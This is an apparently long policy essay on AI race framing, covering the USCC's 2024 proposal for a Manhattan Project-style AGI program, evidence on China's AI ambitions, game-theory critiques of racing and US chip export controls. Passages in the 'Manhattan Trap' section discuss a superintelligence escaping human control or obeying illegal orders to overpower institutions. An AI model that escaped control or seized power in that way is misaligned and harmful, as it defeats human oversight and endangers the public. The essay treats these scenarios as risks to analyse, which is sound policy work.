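It isn't clear what such a program would have had to build to succeed. The commissioners defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains", which is close to the usual meaning. They then added that it would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence. An AI as good as an average lawyer, doctor and programmer would meet the first half of the definition but not the second.

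USCC asked Congress to give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority", and funding to go with it, so that it could hire leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Congress normally provides money a year at a time, which makes it hard to promise a company that the government will still be paying when its data center is finished. Kuiken told Axios that the commission had left the details to the executive branch, and pointed out that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry.

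The second measure was a "DX rating" from the secretary of defense for "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem". This is the higher of two ratings that the government can put on an order, and a supplier must fill orders that carry it before any others. If a hospital and an AGI data center both ordered electrical transformers from the same factory, a DX rating would put the data center first, even if the hospital had ordered months earlier. In 2007 the Pentagon gave the rating to trucks that could protect soldiers in Iraq from roadside bombs.

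None of the commission's recommendations that year concerned the safety of AI, though one requested an investigation of safety certifications for consumer products and medical devices from China. When Axios asked whether humans could lose control of AGI, Kuiken said there were "definitely risks along the way" that people would have to confront. But his main answer was about who should own AGI, not whether anyone could control it. He preferred that the United States have it: "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week."

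Jacob Helberg, then an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and later an under secretary of state, was another prominent supporter. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair by early 2025, also defended the proposal. He expected the Trump administration to accept some regulation eventually, but said he would worry more if Americans were "complacent and asleep at the switch as China surged ahead". Nothing Kuiken, Helberg or Schriver said about the proposal qualifies him as a safety-minded insider. Kuiken did mention risks, but too vaguely to count, and only because a reporter raised the subject.

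The recommendation had no legal force. Congressional leaders appoint the commission's twelve members, and USCC's *2024 Executive Summary* gives their mandate as "to monitor, investigate, and report to Congress". A member of Congress would have had to introduce the idea as a bill, and both chambers would have had to pass and fund it. In securitization theory, the recommendation was a securitizing move, which succeeds only if its audience, in this case Congress, accepts it.

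### The evidence that China was racing

On the day the report came out, Helberg told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely, whose article Rendall and colleagues cite, searched the 793-page report for evidence of this. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI, all in the parts that recommend an American race to build it.

The technology chapter does show that China takes AI seriously. It describes a new $47.5 billion chip fund, subsidies from many provinces and cities, and a plan to increase national computing power by half between 2023 and 2025. But a government can want all this for factories, drones and censorship. The commissioners also found the United States ahead in advanced chips, computing power and AI models. They reported an estimate that Chinese companies were about five years behind in mass-producing the most advanced processors, and thought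 China by itself was "not likely to catch up at scale on high-end AI chips" with current technology.

They had heard other reasons for calm. Ngor Luong, an analyst at CSET, testified before them, and their chapter cites research she wrote with two colleagues on the funds Beijing uses to steer money into technologies such as AI. Most of these funds fall short of their goals because of bad management, unrealistic targets and fear of risk. CSET is one of the think tanks that Liu connects with AGI-race thinking. Its analyst nevertheless gave the commission a good reason to doubt that Chinese spending would succeed, but this made no visible difference to the recommendation.

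Lovely also found basic errors. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and in one place they call OpenAI a model. These errors suggest that nobody who knew much about AI checked the draft, which is worrying when the first recommendation concerns AI. They don't prove the proposal wrong, since a person can misname a chatbot and still be right about where the technology is going.

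A fair objection to Lovely is that a secret program wouldn't show up in public documents. Kuiken's argument for the project starts from that possibility: he told his fellow commissioners to assume that China might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies to warn them. If the first country to reach AGI gained a permanent advantage, waiting for proof would be dangerous. But this argument applies equally whatever China is doing, so it can't support Helberg's claim that China was in fact racing.

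Lovely compares Helberg's claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians and defense officials warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. New intelligence then showed that the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens. One old mistake doesn't make Helberg's claim false, but it is a good reason to be wary of Kuiken's advice about the intelligence agencies, because intelligence corrected the mistake.

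### What became of the proposal

In February 2025, Axios reported that the commissioners were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials. They could cite DeepSeek's new model as an example of Chinese progress. But Congress was busy with the budget, and the new administration had its own plans.

The commission itself moved on to other subjects. According to USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress*, it heard fifty witnesses at six hearings that year, on subjects such as Chinese manufacturing, space and energy. USCC's *Two Loops*, a research paper published in March 2026, repeats the 2024 definition of AGI but describes a different kind of competition, in which Chinese companies use open AI models (which anyone can download and run) in factories, the factories produce data, and the data gives China an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. Even a successful ban on the chips used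 to train AI might not stop this. A Manhattan Project would be poorly suited to this kind of competition because it has no end point.

President Trump's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race", shares the commission's language. Its opening line puts the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. But the policy differs from a Manhattan Project, which is secret and tries to keep its product out of foreign hands. According to Phenomenal World (2025), the administration's priority is now to export American chips, data storage and models around the world. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser at the time, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack".

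The Genesis Mission looks more like what the commission had in mind. Trump created it by executive order in November 2025 and compared it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The Department of Energy, which inherited the original project's laboratories, is to combine their supercomputers and scientific data into a platform for AI research, with help from private companies. But the purpose is to speed up science in fields such as energy and materials, and the order doesn't make AGI a goal. It also couldn't provide the money the commission wanted from Congress.

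By the autumn of 2026 the White House had adopted the word "superintelligence", which the commission had avoided, for a subject of its talks with Beijing. Liu and Widder write that Trump and Xi were expected to continue these talks when they met in Shenzhen in November. Talks can go on during a race, as they did between Washington and Moscow during the Cold War. But the commission did not recommend talks, and its proposal left the two governments little to discuss beyond which of them was ahead.

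### Race framing against regulation

Framing AI as a race has done more to weaken AI rules than to start a government AGI project. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri argues that politicians have accepted a "deregulation sacrifice", giving up safety rules because they expect dominance in AI to make the country secure.

Abiri disputes the benefits they expect in return. He says a lead over China doesn't last, and points out that the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from about 9 percent to 2 percent in thirteen months. He also argues that good rules can help companies innovate, for instance by making customers trust the product, and that weak rules make everyone less secure by making it easier for criminals or hostile governments to misuse AI. If each country abandons its rules for fear of the other, both end up in more danger, which explains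 the title.

The point about short leads is convincing if AI is an ordinary technology that spreads between countries. Aschenbrenner would answer that a lead of a few months could be enough if AI can improve itself by then. So Abiri's argument works better against Sacks, who wants to sell American technology everywhere, than against people who think the race ends with AGI. Abiri also goes too far when he says deregulation guarantees the deployment of AGI that nobody can control. Deregulation may make that more likely, but companies have some reason to avoid it even when no law requires them to.

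Politicians in both parties describe AI as a race with China. In his farewell address, Biden said that "America — not China — must lead the world on the development of AI", and in the same speech he asked for safeguards. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, both spoke of beating China. A politician can talk about a race and still favor rules, as Biden did. His administration required developers of the largest models to report on their safety tests, a requirement Trump revoked on his first day in office.

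Another version of the argument has nothing to do with speed. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) finds "AI nationalism" throughout a series of Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024. The term means the belief that American AI companies serve the country's interests and spread its values. Rijul Gupta, who runs DeepMedia AI, told senators that something had to be done but cautioned them against adopting China's rules. On this view, strict regulation is bad partly because it is what Beijing does. A senator persuaded by this could decide to leave companies alone even if she thought America was comfortably ahead.

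People worried about AI risk have had warnings about China used against them. In 2024 many of them supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have made companies test their most powerful models for dangers before release. Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website which warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, saying that it singled out the largest models regardless of how people used them, so the warning about China may not have been decisive.

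The argument has clearly failed at least once. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to bar states from regulating AI for ten years. Lobbyists said this would help in the race with China, and an advertising campaign warned that "we can't let China get the upper hand", according to Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Senators who say America must beat China will still vote against a measure presented as a way to do it, especially when their own states' laws are at stake.

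The framing may have more effect inside the Pentagon, where no such vote is needed. Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, ordered the armed forces to put AI into a range of military systems and told them to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". "Alignment" is safety researchers' word for making an AI do what people intend. Hegseth had evidently heard of the problem, and he mentioned it only to say that it mattered less than speed. Critics of safety-minded insiders predict this reaction when the military learns about AI risk, though nothing here shows that an insider taught him the word.

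The damage can also reach China. Policy analyst Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the White House released the AI Action Plan. One Chinese participant told the group that the plan's first line, about global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

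## How did people worried about AI risk answer the proposal?

Few people who worried about AI risk welcomed the commission's proposal in public. Some answered that China was not racing to AGI, so the United States would be racing alone. Others argued that a race would be a mistake even if China had joined it. A smaller number wanted a government AGI project, but for different reasons than the commission's.

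### Is China racing to AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues on factual grounds that the Chinese race to superintelligence is a fiction in *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, a chapter in a 2026 book on AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that makes the same point more bluntly: "A race needs at least two competitors trying to win." According to that passage, the actual race to AGI is mostly between American companies.

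China's published plans largely support him. The AI+ Initiative never mentions AGI and aims for an adoption rate above 70 percent for AI agents and AI-equipped devices by 2027, and above 90 percent by 2030. In its recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which runs from 2026 to 2030, the Communist Party also calls for AI throughout the economy, but it reserves the phrase "extraordinary measures" for chips, machine tools, basic software and a few other fields.

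Chinese investment is large, but it doesn't look like a crash program. In early 2025, Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) over five years for the whole AI supply chain. Alibaba promised at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years for AI and cloud computing. Microsoft alone expected to spend about $80 billion on AI data centers in a single year. But spending is an imperfect guide to ambition, because American export controls limit how many advanced chips Chinese companies can buy.

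Rendall and colleagues add that they don't yet see the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. DeepSeek lets anyone download its models, which would make little sense in a secret race for world domination. But Beijing has reportedly told the heads of Chinese AI companies to avoid traveling to the United States, for security reasons.

The best evidence against Ó hÉigeartaigh comes from the heads of Chinese labs. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, has said for years that his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. The Politburo also said in April 2023 that China should attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a phrase that can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI". So some Chinese companies are in the race to AGI too. But their government may not share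 their goal, just as most of Washington paid no attention for years while OpenAI pursued AGI.

Abiri put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at about 2 percent. This narrow gap shows what Chinese companies can do, but it is little evidence of what Beijing has decided. It does affect how long the United States could safely wait. If Chinese leaders changed their minds next year, they would have good companies to build on, and Kuiken's fear of a surprise would look more reasonable. Rendall and colleagues think American talk of a race could itself cause that change, as Werner had warned three months before the commission reported.

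A 2025 article in The National Interest argues that China is already the country applying the lessons of the Manhattan Project to AI. But the article is about AI for warfare, and an army that wants better drones doesn't necessarily want AGI.

So Helberg had no good public basis for saying in 2024 that China was racing to AGI. But it's harder to be confident that China won't start racing. Published plans can't show what its leaders have decided in private, and most governments have changed their minds about AI since 2017.

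Better intelligence about Chinese AI would help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that Western observers have tended to overestimate China's progress, and recommends that any American AGI project devote significant resources to finding out how advanced Chinese AI really is. Analysts could monitor the electricity that Chinese data centers use, estimate how many chips are smuggled in, and keep lists of the most important researchers. A safety-minded insider would be well suited to this work, though if she found a Chinese crash program, reporting it honestly could intensify the race.

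The original Manhattan Project suggests that an official who wants to correct a false belief about a rival should do it before the project starts. Its scientists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) recounts that Hitler decided against a crash program in June 1942, because his experts thought it would take three or four years, too long to affect the war. Late in 1944, an Allied intelligence mission found papers showing that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb. The work at Los Alamos went on. By then the project had thousands of workers, an enormous budget and another enemy, Japan. Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience.

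### Why a race might defeat its own purpose

Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis and Gideon Futerman of Oxford answered the commission in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), published a month after its report. They don't dispute the commission's beliefs about China. They accept the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence and argue that those same assumptions make the race a terrible idea.

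Their first assumption is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a "decisive military advantage", the military part of a decisive strategic advantage. That state's military power would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could catch up or step in if it grew gradually. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence.

The second assumption is that governments are rational, understand what superintelligence could do, and care most about their own survival. A government that didn't understand this would have no reason to race.

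Katzke and Futerman argue first that the race could lead to war. Suppose Chinese leaders learn that an American data center is a year away from producing a superintelligence that could disarm them. If they share the racers' beliefs, they would expect to lose their independence for good if they waited. They might prefer to attack the data center with hackers or conventional missiles, and gamble that the United States wouldn't start a nuclear war over it. In one war game the paper cites, the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict.

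Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this, and think none of them works. China might not realize what superintelligence could do, but then it wouldn't be racing and the United States would have no need to. The United States might hide its project, but data centers that large use too much electricity and too many chips to stay secret. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a race so close that the United States no longer had Aschenbrenner's "healthy lead" and neither side could slow down for safety without risking a loss.

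Spying makes the problem worse, because the American lead disappears if China can steal the American model weights, and China has more reason to attack if it can't.

Rendall and colleagues are less sure about the danger of war. They find it hard to imagine a country attacking a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computer research. But they point to the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a shift in the balance of power. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in that crisis at "1 in 3 to even", according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*.

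The second danger is losing control of the superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman argue that the racers' own assumptions make this danger worse, though they don't estimate how likely it is. An AI that could defeat the world's armies would be catastrophic if nobody could control it. If its abilities grew suddenly, existing methods of control might not work on the much more capable system, and researchers would have little time to adapt them. A race also gives governments a reason to move people and money from safety research to making the AI stronger.

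The third danger is that the winner's own democracy might not survive. If a superintelligence can overpower China, whoever controls it can probably overpower Congress and the courts too. An obedient AI might carry out illegal orders that soldiers could refuse. Katzke and Futerman add that a government in a race would have to build the system quickly and in secret, leaving the public no chance to decide how anyone may use it.

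This last danger is real but a weaker deterrent than the other two. Katzke and Futerman treat the United States as a single actor that would lose by becoming a dictatorship, but the president who would control the superintelligence might not see that as a loss.

Some readers will doubt the first assumption, that superintelligence would let anyone dominate the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if the winner can't dominate the losers, perhaps because spies quickly spread the technology, then winning is worth less than the racers think. A race still speeds up the automation of warfare, encourages secrecy and takes time away from safety research. Together, the two papers make a race harder to defend, because a larger prize also makes competing for it more dangerous.

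### When would a government choose to race?

A common reply is that governments will race anyway, because neither can trust the other. Katzke and Futerman answer with game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer that neither did. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as it expects the other to do the same, and races only out of fear that the other won't. Katzke and Futerman think the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, because a government that won alone could still lose control of what it built.

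An example with invented numbers shows how much depends on this. The table gives the value of each outcome to the United States, with higher numbers being better. China's values are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China refrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States refrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **United States races** | 3 | 1 |

Suppose Washington thinks China will refrain with probability *p*. Refraining is then worth 4*p* on average for Washington, and racing is worth 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 2*p* + 1. Refraining is better when 4*p* is greater than 2*p* + 1, or when *p* is above one half.

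If the value of racing alone rises from 3 to 5 and nothing else changes, racing is worth 5*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. This is always more than 4*p*, the value of not racing. The trust dilemma has then become a prisoner's dilemma, and the United States should race even if it is certain that China won't.

In this example, an official could change the decision by changing what her superiors believe about China. If they think there is a 40 percent chance that China will refrain, racing looks better, by 1.8 to 1.6. If she convinces them that the chance is 60 percent, refraining looks better, by 2.4 to 2.2.

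She could also change how much they value winning. If she convinced them that the winner would probably lose control of its superintelligence, the value of racing alone might fall from 3 to 2, and they would refrain if they thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that China would refrain too. But if they took in only how powerful superintelligence would be, the value of racing alone could rise to 5, and telling them that China's plans were modest would make no difference. So an honest official who worried about AI could temper the race or amplify it, depending on what they took from her briefings.

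Katzke and Futerman's own numbers are much more favorable to restraint. Their table, read in the way that fits their text, gives 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for refraining alone. A government with those values should refrain if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will. This is why they think an agreement could work without perfect inspections. But they chose the numbers to illustrate a trust dilemma, so the numbers aren't evidence that governments are in one.

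They also describe a government that would race. It believes there is a 10 percent chance that it would lose control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If it regards defeat by China as no better than human extinction, it will take the 10 percent risk. If an analyst persuaded it that the chance of China building one was only 5 percent, it would decide not to race.

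The obvious objection is that leaders may value winning more than Katzke and Futerman assume. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer, called Chinese "global dominance" the single greatest risk of AI. Someone who believes that might well put the value of racing alone at 5. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the Manhattan Project, took the opposite view. When his colleagues considered whether the first atomic test could set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to be enslaved by the Nazis than to risk ending mankind.

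The paper assumes that leaders put survival first, so it doesn't show which attitude today's leaders would take. The assumption is deliberate, because most people who advocate racing present it as self-defense. But the paper's conclusion doesn't apply to a leader who wants to dominate the world or who doesn't believe that the AI could escape control.

Katzke and Futerman also have to show that each side could check on the other. Inspectors need to see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much they learn military secrets, and political scientists think this is a main reason arms control is rare. Katzke and Futerman accept that a treaty covering all AI would fail for this reason, since armies and businesses use much the same systems. They are more hopeful about a treaty covering only superintelligence, because superintelligence would require the largest data centers, which satellites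 can see, and because no economy depends on it yet. Whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring devices on chips could also help.

This seems too optimistic. The companies closest to superintelligence also sell chatbots and programming tools, which they develop in the same data centers. An inspector could count the chips but would still have to work out what the company meant to build with them. Katzke and Futerman concede that inspection would get harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use fewer chips. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

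For that reason, Rendall and colleagues put more faith in sharing safety research. No government wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorized people from using a nuclear weapon. A similar exchange about AI wouldn't require inspections or even an agreement. Sharing could still backfire if a method for making an AI obey its operators also made the AI more useful as a weapon.

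### Is AI enough like the bomb?

Both the commission and its critics rely on comparisons with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons thinks these comparisons have misdirected AI policy. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) notes that Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025. She argues that the US government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and that a race doesn't allow for either.

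Gibbons does think the comparison is useful in one respect. Both nuclear weapons and AI can give one person enormous responsibility. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. The head of an AI company can likewise decide to release a model that could eventually harm millions of people, though the harm would take longer and depend on what other people do with the model. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first, and similar worries have arisen about the heads of AI companies.

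The historian Adam Tooze objects that comparing AI to the Manhattan Project is too flattering. In *不，人工智能竞赛不是当代的“曼哈顿计划”* (roughly, "No, the AI race is not today's Manhattan Project"; Caixin, 2026), he writes that talk of Los Alamos creates urgency and drama but is also oddly reassuring. The government started and controlled the Manhattan Project, while AI grew out of private companies and the commercial logic behind search engines and advertising.

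If Tooze is right, officials have less power over an AI race than the commission implies. A president in 1944 could have stopped work on the bomb, but AI companies would carry on even if a president today refused to fund an AGI project. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), the nuclear-policy experts Christopher David LaRoche and Ankit Panda argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Governing AI at home would also make an agreement with China more credible, since Washington can't convincingly promise restraint on behalf of companies it doesn't control.

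### The best case for a government project

A person can want a government AGI project without believing that China is racing. In May 2023, eighteen months before the commission reported, the economist Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety". He wanted the leading companies to tell the government their plans in confidence, agree on safety methods, and do their most dangerous work in highly secure government data centers.

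A project like this could improve security, which Aschenbrenner thought the companies neglected. The government has decades of practice in vetting staff and guarding dangerous secrets. But Katzke and Futerman point out that Soviet spies penetrated the original Manhattan Project. They add that strict security might drive away the best researchers, and that putting everything in a few places would make the project easier to attack. Even so, a guarded federal site would probably be harder to steal from than an office in San Francisco.

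A federal project could also improve oversight. The heads of a few companies now decide what to build and when to release it, which troubles Gibbons. A federal project would answer to the president and congressional committees. But the project would be largely secret, so only a few members of Congress might know enough to question it. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower a dictator at home. They also doubt that the current administration cares much about whether a superintelligence would do what people want.

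The most convincing argument is that one project would end the race among American companies. A company that pauses to investigate a strange result may lose customers to a competitor that doesn't. A single national project could pause without that risk, as long as it was well ahead of China.

The commission wanted to give several companies long contracts and first claim on supplies. It did not ask them to merge their work, and it did not propose giving anyone the power to stop that work. The companies would have kept competing, with more money. A good argument for a single, cautious project therefore does little to support the commission's proposal. And even a cautious project could set off a security dilemma.

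### Did the safety community help bring it about?

On the day the commission reported, a user called Larks posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many people who work on AI risk belong to it or have taken its money. The post, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative* (Larks, 2024), only passed on a Reuters report, but commenters argued about blame.

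A commenter called sapphire, who had spent the day crying, wrote, "We were totally careless and self aggrandizing," and pointed out that many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay and that the groundwork for it existed before he began writing. Michael Dickens was also sad, but he didn't feel that he had contributed and couldn't see what he should have done to prevent the proposal. Another commenter, akash, thought Aschenbrenner had probably influenced the commission, but asked whether the community had made him write his chapter on beating China. As far as akash knew, the consensus in the movement was against starting a great power war.

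Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote the most popular reply in the exchange. He thought a good part of Aschenbrenner's influence and intellectual growth came from the community and its ideas, and doubted that Aschenbrenner would have written the essay without it. Aschenbrenner had worked for the FTX Future Fund, a charity close to effective altruism. Akash didn't dispute this, but denied that it made everyone in the movement responsible. He argued that nobody could have built nuclear weapons without the physicists of the 1930s either, and that it isn't clear better ethical norms among physicists would have stopped the bomb.

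Habryka and akash were mostly answering different questions. A community can help cause something that nearly all its members oppose. Whether it deserves blame depends on what its members could have foreseen, and by 2024 Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had been warning for six years about framing AI development as a race.

The discussion then moved to policies that people worried about AI risk had openly supported. Karthik Tadepalli argued that the chip export controls were enough to start an arms race by themselves, because they were a declaration of hostility to China and pushed the two economies apart. He thought they were hard to justify without believing that a race was under way or coming. Habryka wouldn't go that far, but he had thought at the time that the work on export controls was bad and likely to make a race worse. The way people celebrated it had helped convince him that the movement's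 future work on AI policy would probably do net harm.

These opinions come from a handful of people, and the most popular comment had 24 points. None of the commenters offered evidence that Aschenbrenner's essay had reached the commissioners. One commenter asked how often Congress follows the commission's top recommendation and got no answer. David Mathers suggested that Ivanka Trump, who had shared the essay with her followers, might matter more than the commission because her father cares so much about personal loyalty.

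## Did safety-minded officials intensify the rivalry through chip export controls?

The chip export controls that Karthik Tadepalli and Oliver Habryka argued about are the most complete example of what safety-minded officials did in office. On October 7, 2022, the Biden administration cut China off from the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Several of the officials behind the controls came from one think tank and had published their opinions before taking office. Some of them, and some of their opponents in the administration, have since described what happened.

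### What the controls banned

Training a large AI model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so each chip has to both calculate and communicate quickly. The 2022 rule applied to chips that could perform at least 300 trillion operations a second and exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second. Selling one to China required a license, which the Commerce Department would deny by default. Chips for game consoles, which calculate quickly but work alone, remained legal to sell there.

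If the administration had stopped there, Chinese companies could have designed their own chips and sold them to the customers Nvidia had lost. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, which describes the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill", explains how the rule prevented this. Factories abroad could no longer make advanced AI chips for Chinese designers. China also couldn't buy the equipment to make such chips at home, or American parts for building that equipment. The US government could restrict foreign factories because it claims authority, under the foreign direct product rule, over goods made anywhere with American tools or know-how.

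Nvidia soon designed two modified chips for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800, that fell outside the rule. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* attributes gaps like this partly to fixed technical criteria. In October 2023 the Commerce Department banned both chips. Its new test counted total performance and performance density (roughly, how much a chip can do for its size), so it also covered some gaming chips. In December 2024 the department extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips need and to more types of manufacturing equipment. In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, his administration issued an "AI diffusion" rule that put conditions on chip sales around the world.

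### From a think tank to the White House

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and with Jason Matheny as its director. Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) interviewed 33 former Biden officials about China policy. They report that institutes such as CSET had been working since Trump's first term on ways to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China's military. The Wire China, which spoke to more than two dozen current and former officials, says Ben Buchanan, Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan helped write CSET's reports on the subject. By 2021 all three and Matheny had joined the Biden administration.

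Matheny is the only one of the four who clearly counts as a safety-minded insider. He worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and published a 2007 article on reducing the risk of human extinction. In September 2020 he asked the House Budget Committee for export controls, coordinated with allies, on equipment for making advanced chips. The next year he became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. He left to run RAND in July 2022, three months before the rule came out.

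Chhabra was senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council (NSC), the president's foreign policy staff. Several former officials told The Wire China that he was a key architect of the controls because he got the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to cooperate. He made his remarks about AI safety on the Freeman Spogli Institute's podcast after he left government. In an interview that Carnegie quotes, he summed up the administration's work on technology as resistance to "the tech war that China had been waging against us for decades".

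Buchanan later led much of Biden's AI policy from the office of the White House chief of staff. Before entering government, he wrote a guide to machine learning for policymakers, which his host praised at a CSIS talk (2024). He also wrote *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, a book about how countries that hack one another for defensive reasons can frighten one another into conflict. So at least one of the four understood security dilemmas well. His books are about conflict between states, so any inference that he was safety-minded rests on his later AI policy work, which included safety testing.

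Khan joined the NSC staff and helped design the controls. In a 2020 paper with Carrick Flynn, who came from an AI governance center at Oxford, he proposed denying China the equipment to make advanced chips, so that it would have to keep importing those chips from democracies. In testimony to the Senate in March 2021, he asked for tight controls on exports to human rights abusers and for work with China to build confidence and "avoid races to the bottom". People worried about AI accidents often talk this way, but so do trade negotiators, so the claim that Khan feared a catastrophe is also an inference.

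### Did fear of AGI make the policy harsher?

In Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), Jacob Davis argued that longtermists were key players in Biden's decision to impose the chip export controls. Longtermists give great weight to how our actions affect the distant future, and many work on preventing human extinction. Davis thought they wanted a harder China policy because they feared authoritarian governments having advanced AI. In a second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the controls gave "every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET.

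Paul Triolo's account in The Cairo Review starts with compute governance, an idea from AI safety research whose supporters want to control AI by controlling the hardware it needs. Triolo thinks they may have been right to worry about terrorists getting advanced AI, but he thinks applying the idea almost exclusively to China was clearly a mistake. He also says that former CSET officials heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser.

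The interviews largely support Davis and Triolo on who drove the policy. According to Carnegie, it was the NSC's technology staff. Sullivan and other cabinet-level officials approved the staff's strategy paper in the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready late that year. The staff then had to overcome opposition inside the administration. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, expected China to catch up regardless and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo tended to agree, and Nvidia lobbied hard against the controls. Biden sided with the NSC. If different people had been on the NSC staff, the Treasury might well have secured a milder rule.

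The NSC staff assumed that AI would keep improving as developers used more computing power, so a small early restriction would have large effects later. Suppose, hypothetically, that American and Chinese companies start with equal computing power, and that the Americans quadruple theirs every year while export controls hold the Chinese to doubling. The Americans would have twice as much as the Chinese after one year and 32 times as much after five.

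The same assumption helps explain a change that Sullivan announced in September 2022. The United States had tried to stay a couple of generations ahead of China in chips, but now it would seek "as large of a lead as possible". Enough older chips can do the work of the newest ones, so China might still keep up in AI if it could buy chips two generations old. People worried about AI risk had taken this link between computing power and AI progress seriously for years, but so had the leading AI companies, which the NSC staff consulted informally.

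It is less clear that the staff feared AGI. Carnegie reports that Biden officials considered restrictions essential to winning the race to AGI. But these officials were looking back after ChatGPT had made AGI a common subject in Washington, which may have affected how they remembered their reasons. Transformer says concerns over AGI partly drove the policy, but it also says key officials grew more concerned after ChatGPT, which came out almost eight weeks after the rule. Chris Miller, who wrote a history of the chip industry, identifies the "real cause" as the NSC's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI (quoted in Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026)). Officials could have reached that conclusion without expecting AGI.

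The content of the rule is also evidence about motive. Someone who fears that nobody can control advanced AI has a reason to slow American companies too, especially since they were ahead, but the controls slowed only Chinese companies. If fear of catastrophe was behind the controls, it was mostly fear of what Beijing would do with powerful AI, and a China hawk who had never thought about AI safety could share that fear.

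### Were the controls a form of arms control?

A defender of these officials could say they were gaining time for safety work, as Aschenbrenner hoped to do with his "healthy lead", and for governments to write rules. Unlike a Manhattan Project, denying chips to China also slows China without directly speeding up the United States. One former official interviewed for the Carnegie paper said that keeping large clusters of advanced chips in trusted countries was like building "a nonproliferation regime for supercomputers".

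The diffusion rule fits this description best. Alan Estevez, who ran the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security under Biden, defends it in The Wire China's *Alan Estevez on Why Export Controls Work*. He says foreign companies that wanted many chips would have had to guard them against hackers and intruders and control who could use them remotely. Rules like these could protect a dangerous AI model from thieves of any nationality. The administration also used some of the time to make rules at home, such as Biden's 2023 executive order on AI.

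But arms control normally limits both sides. Even the nuclear nonproliferation treaty is a bargain in which countries with nuclear weapons promise to work toward disarmament and to share civilian technology. The United States imposed the chip controls without accepting any limits itself or offering China anything in return. When The Wire China asked Estevez whether Beijing could have done anything to get the controls loosened, he replied that they were good until China could make something equally good. He brought up arms control only to explain how Trump might trade the controls away in a larger deal.

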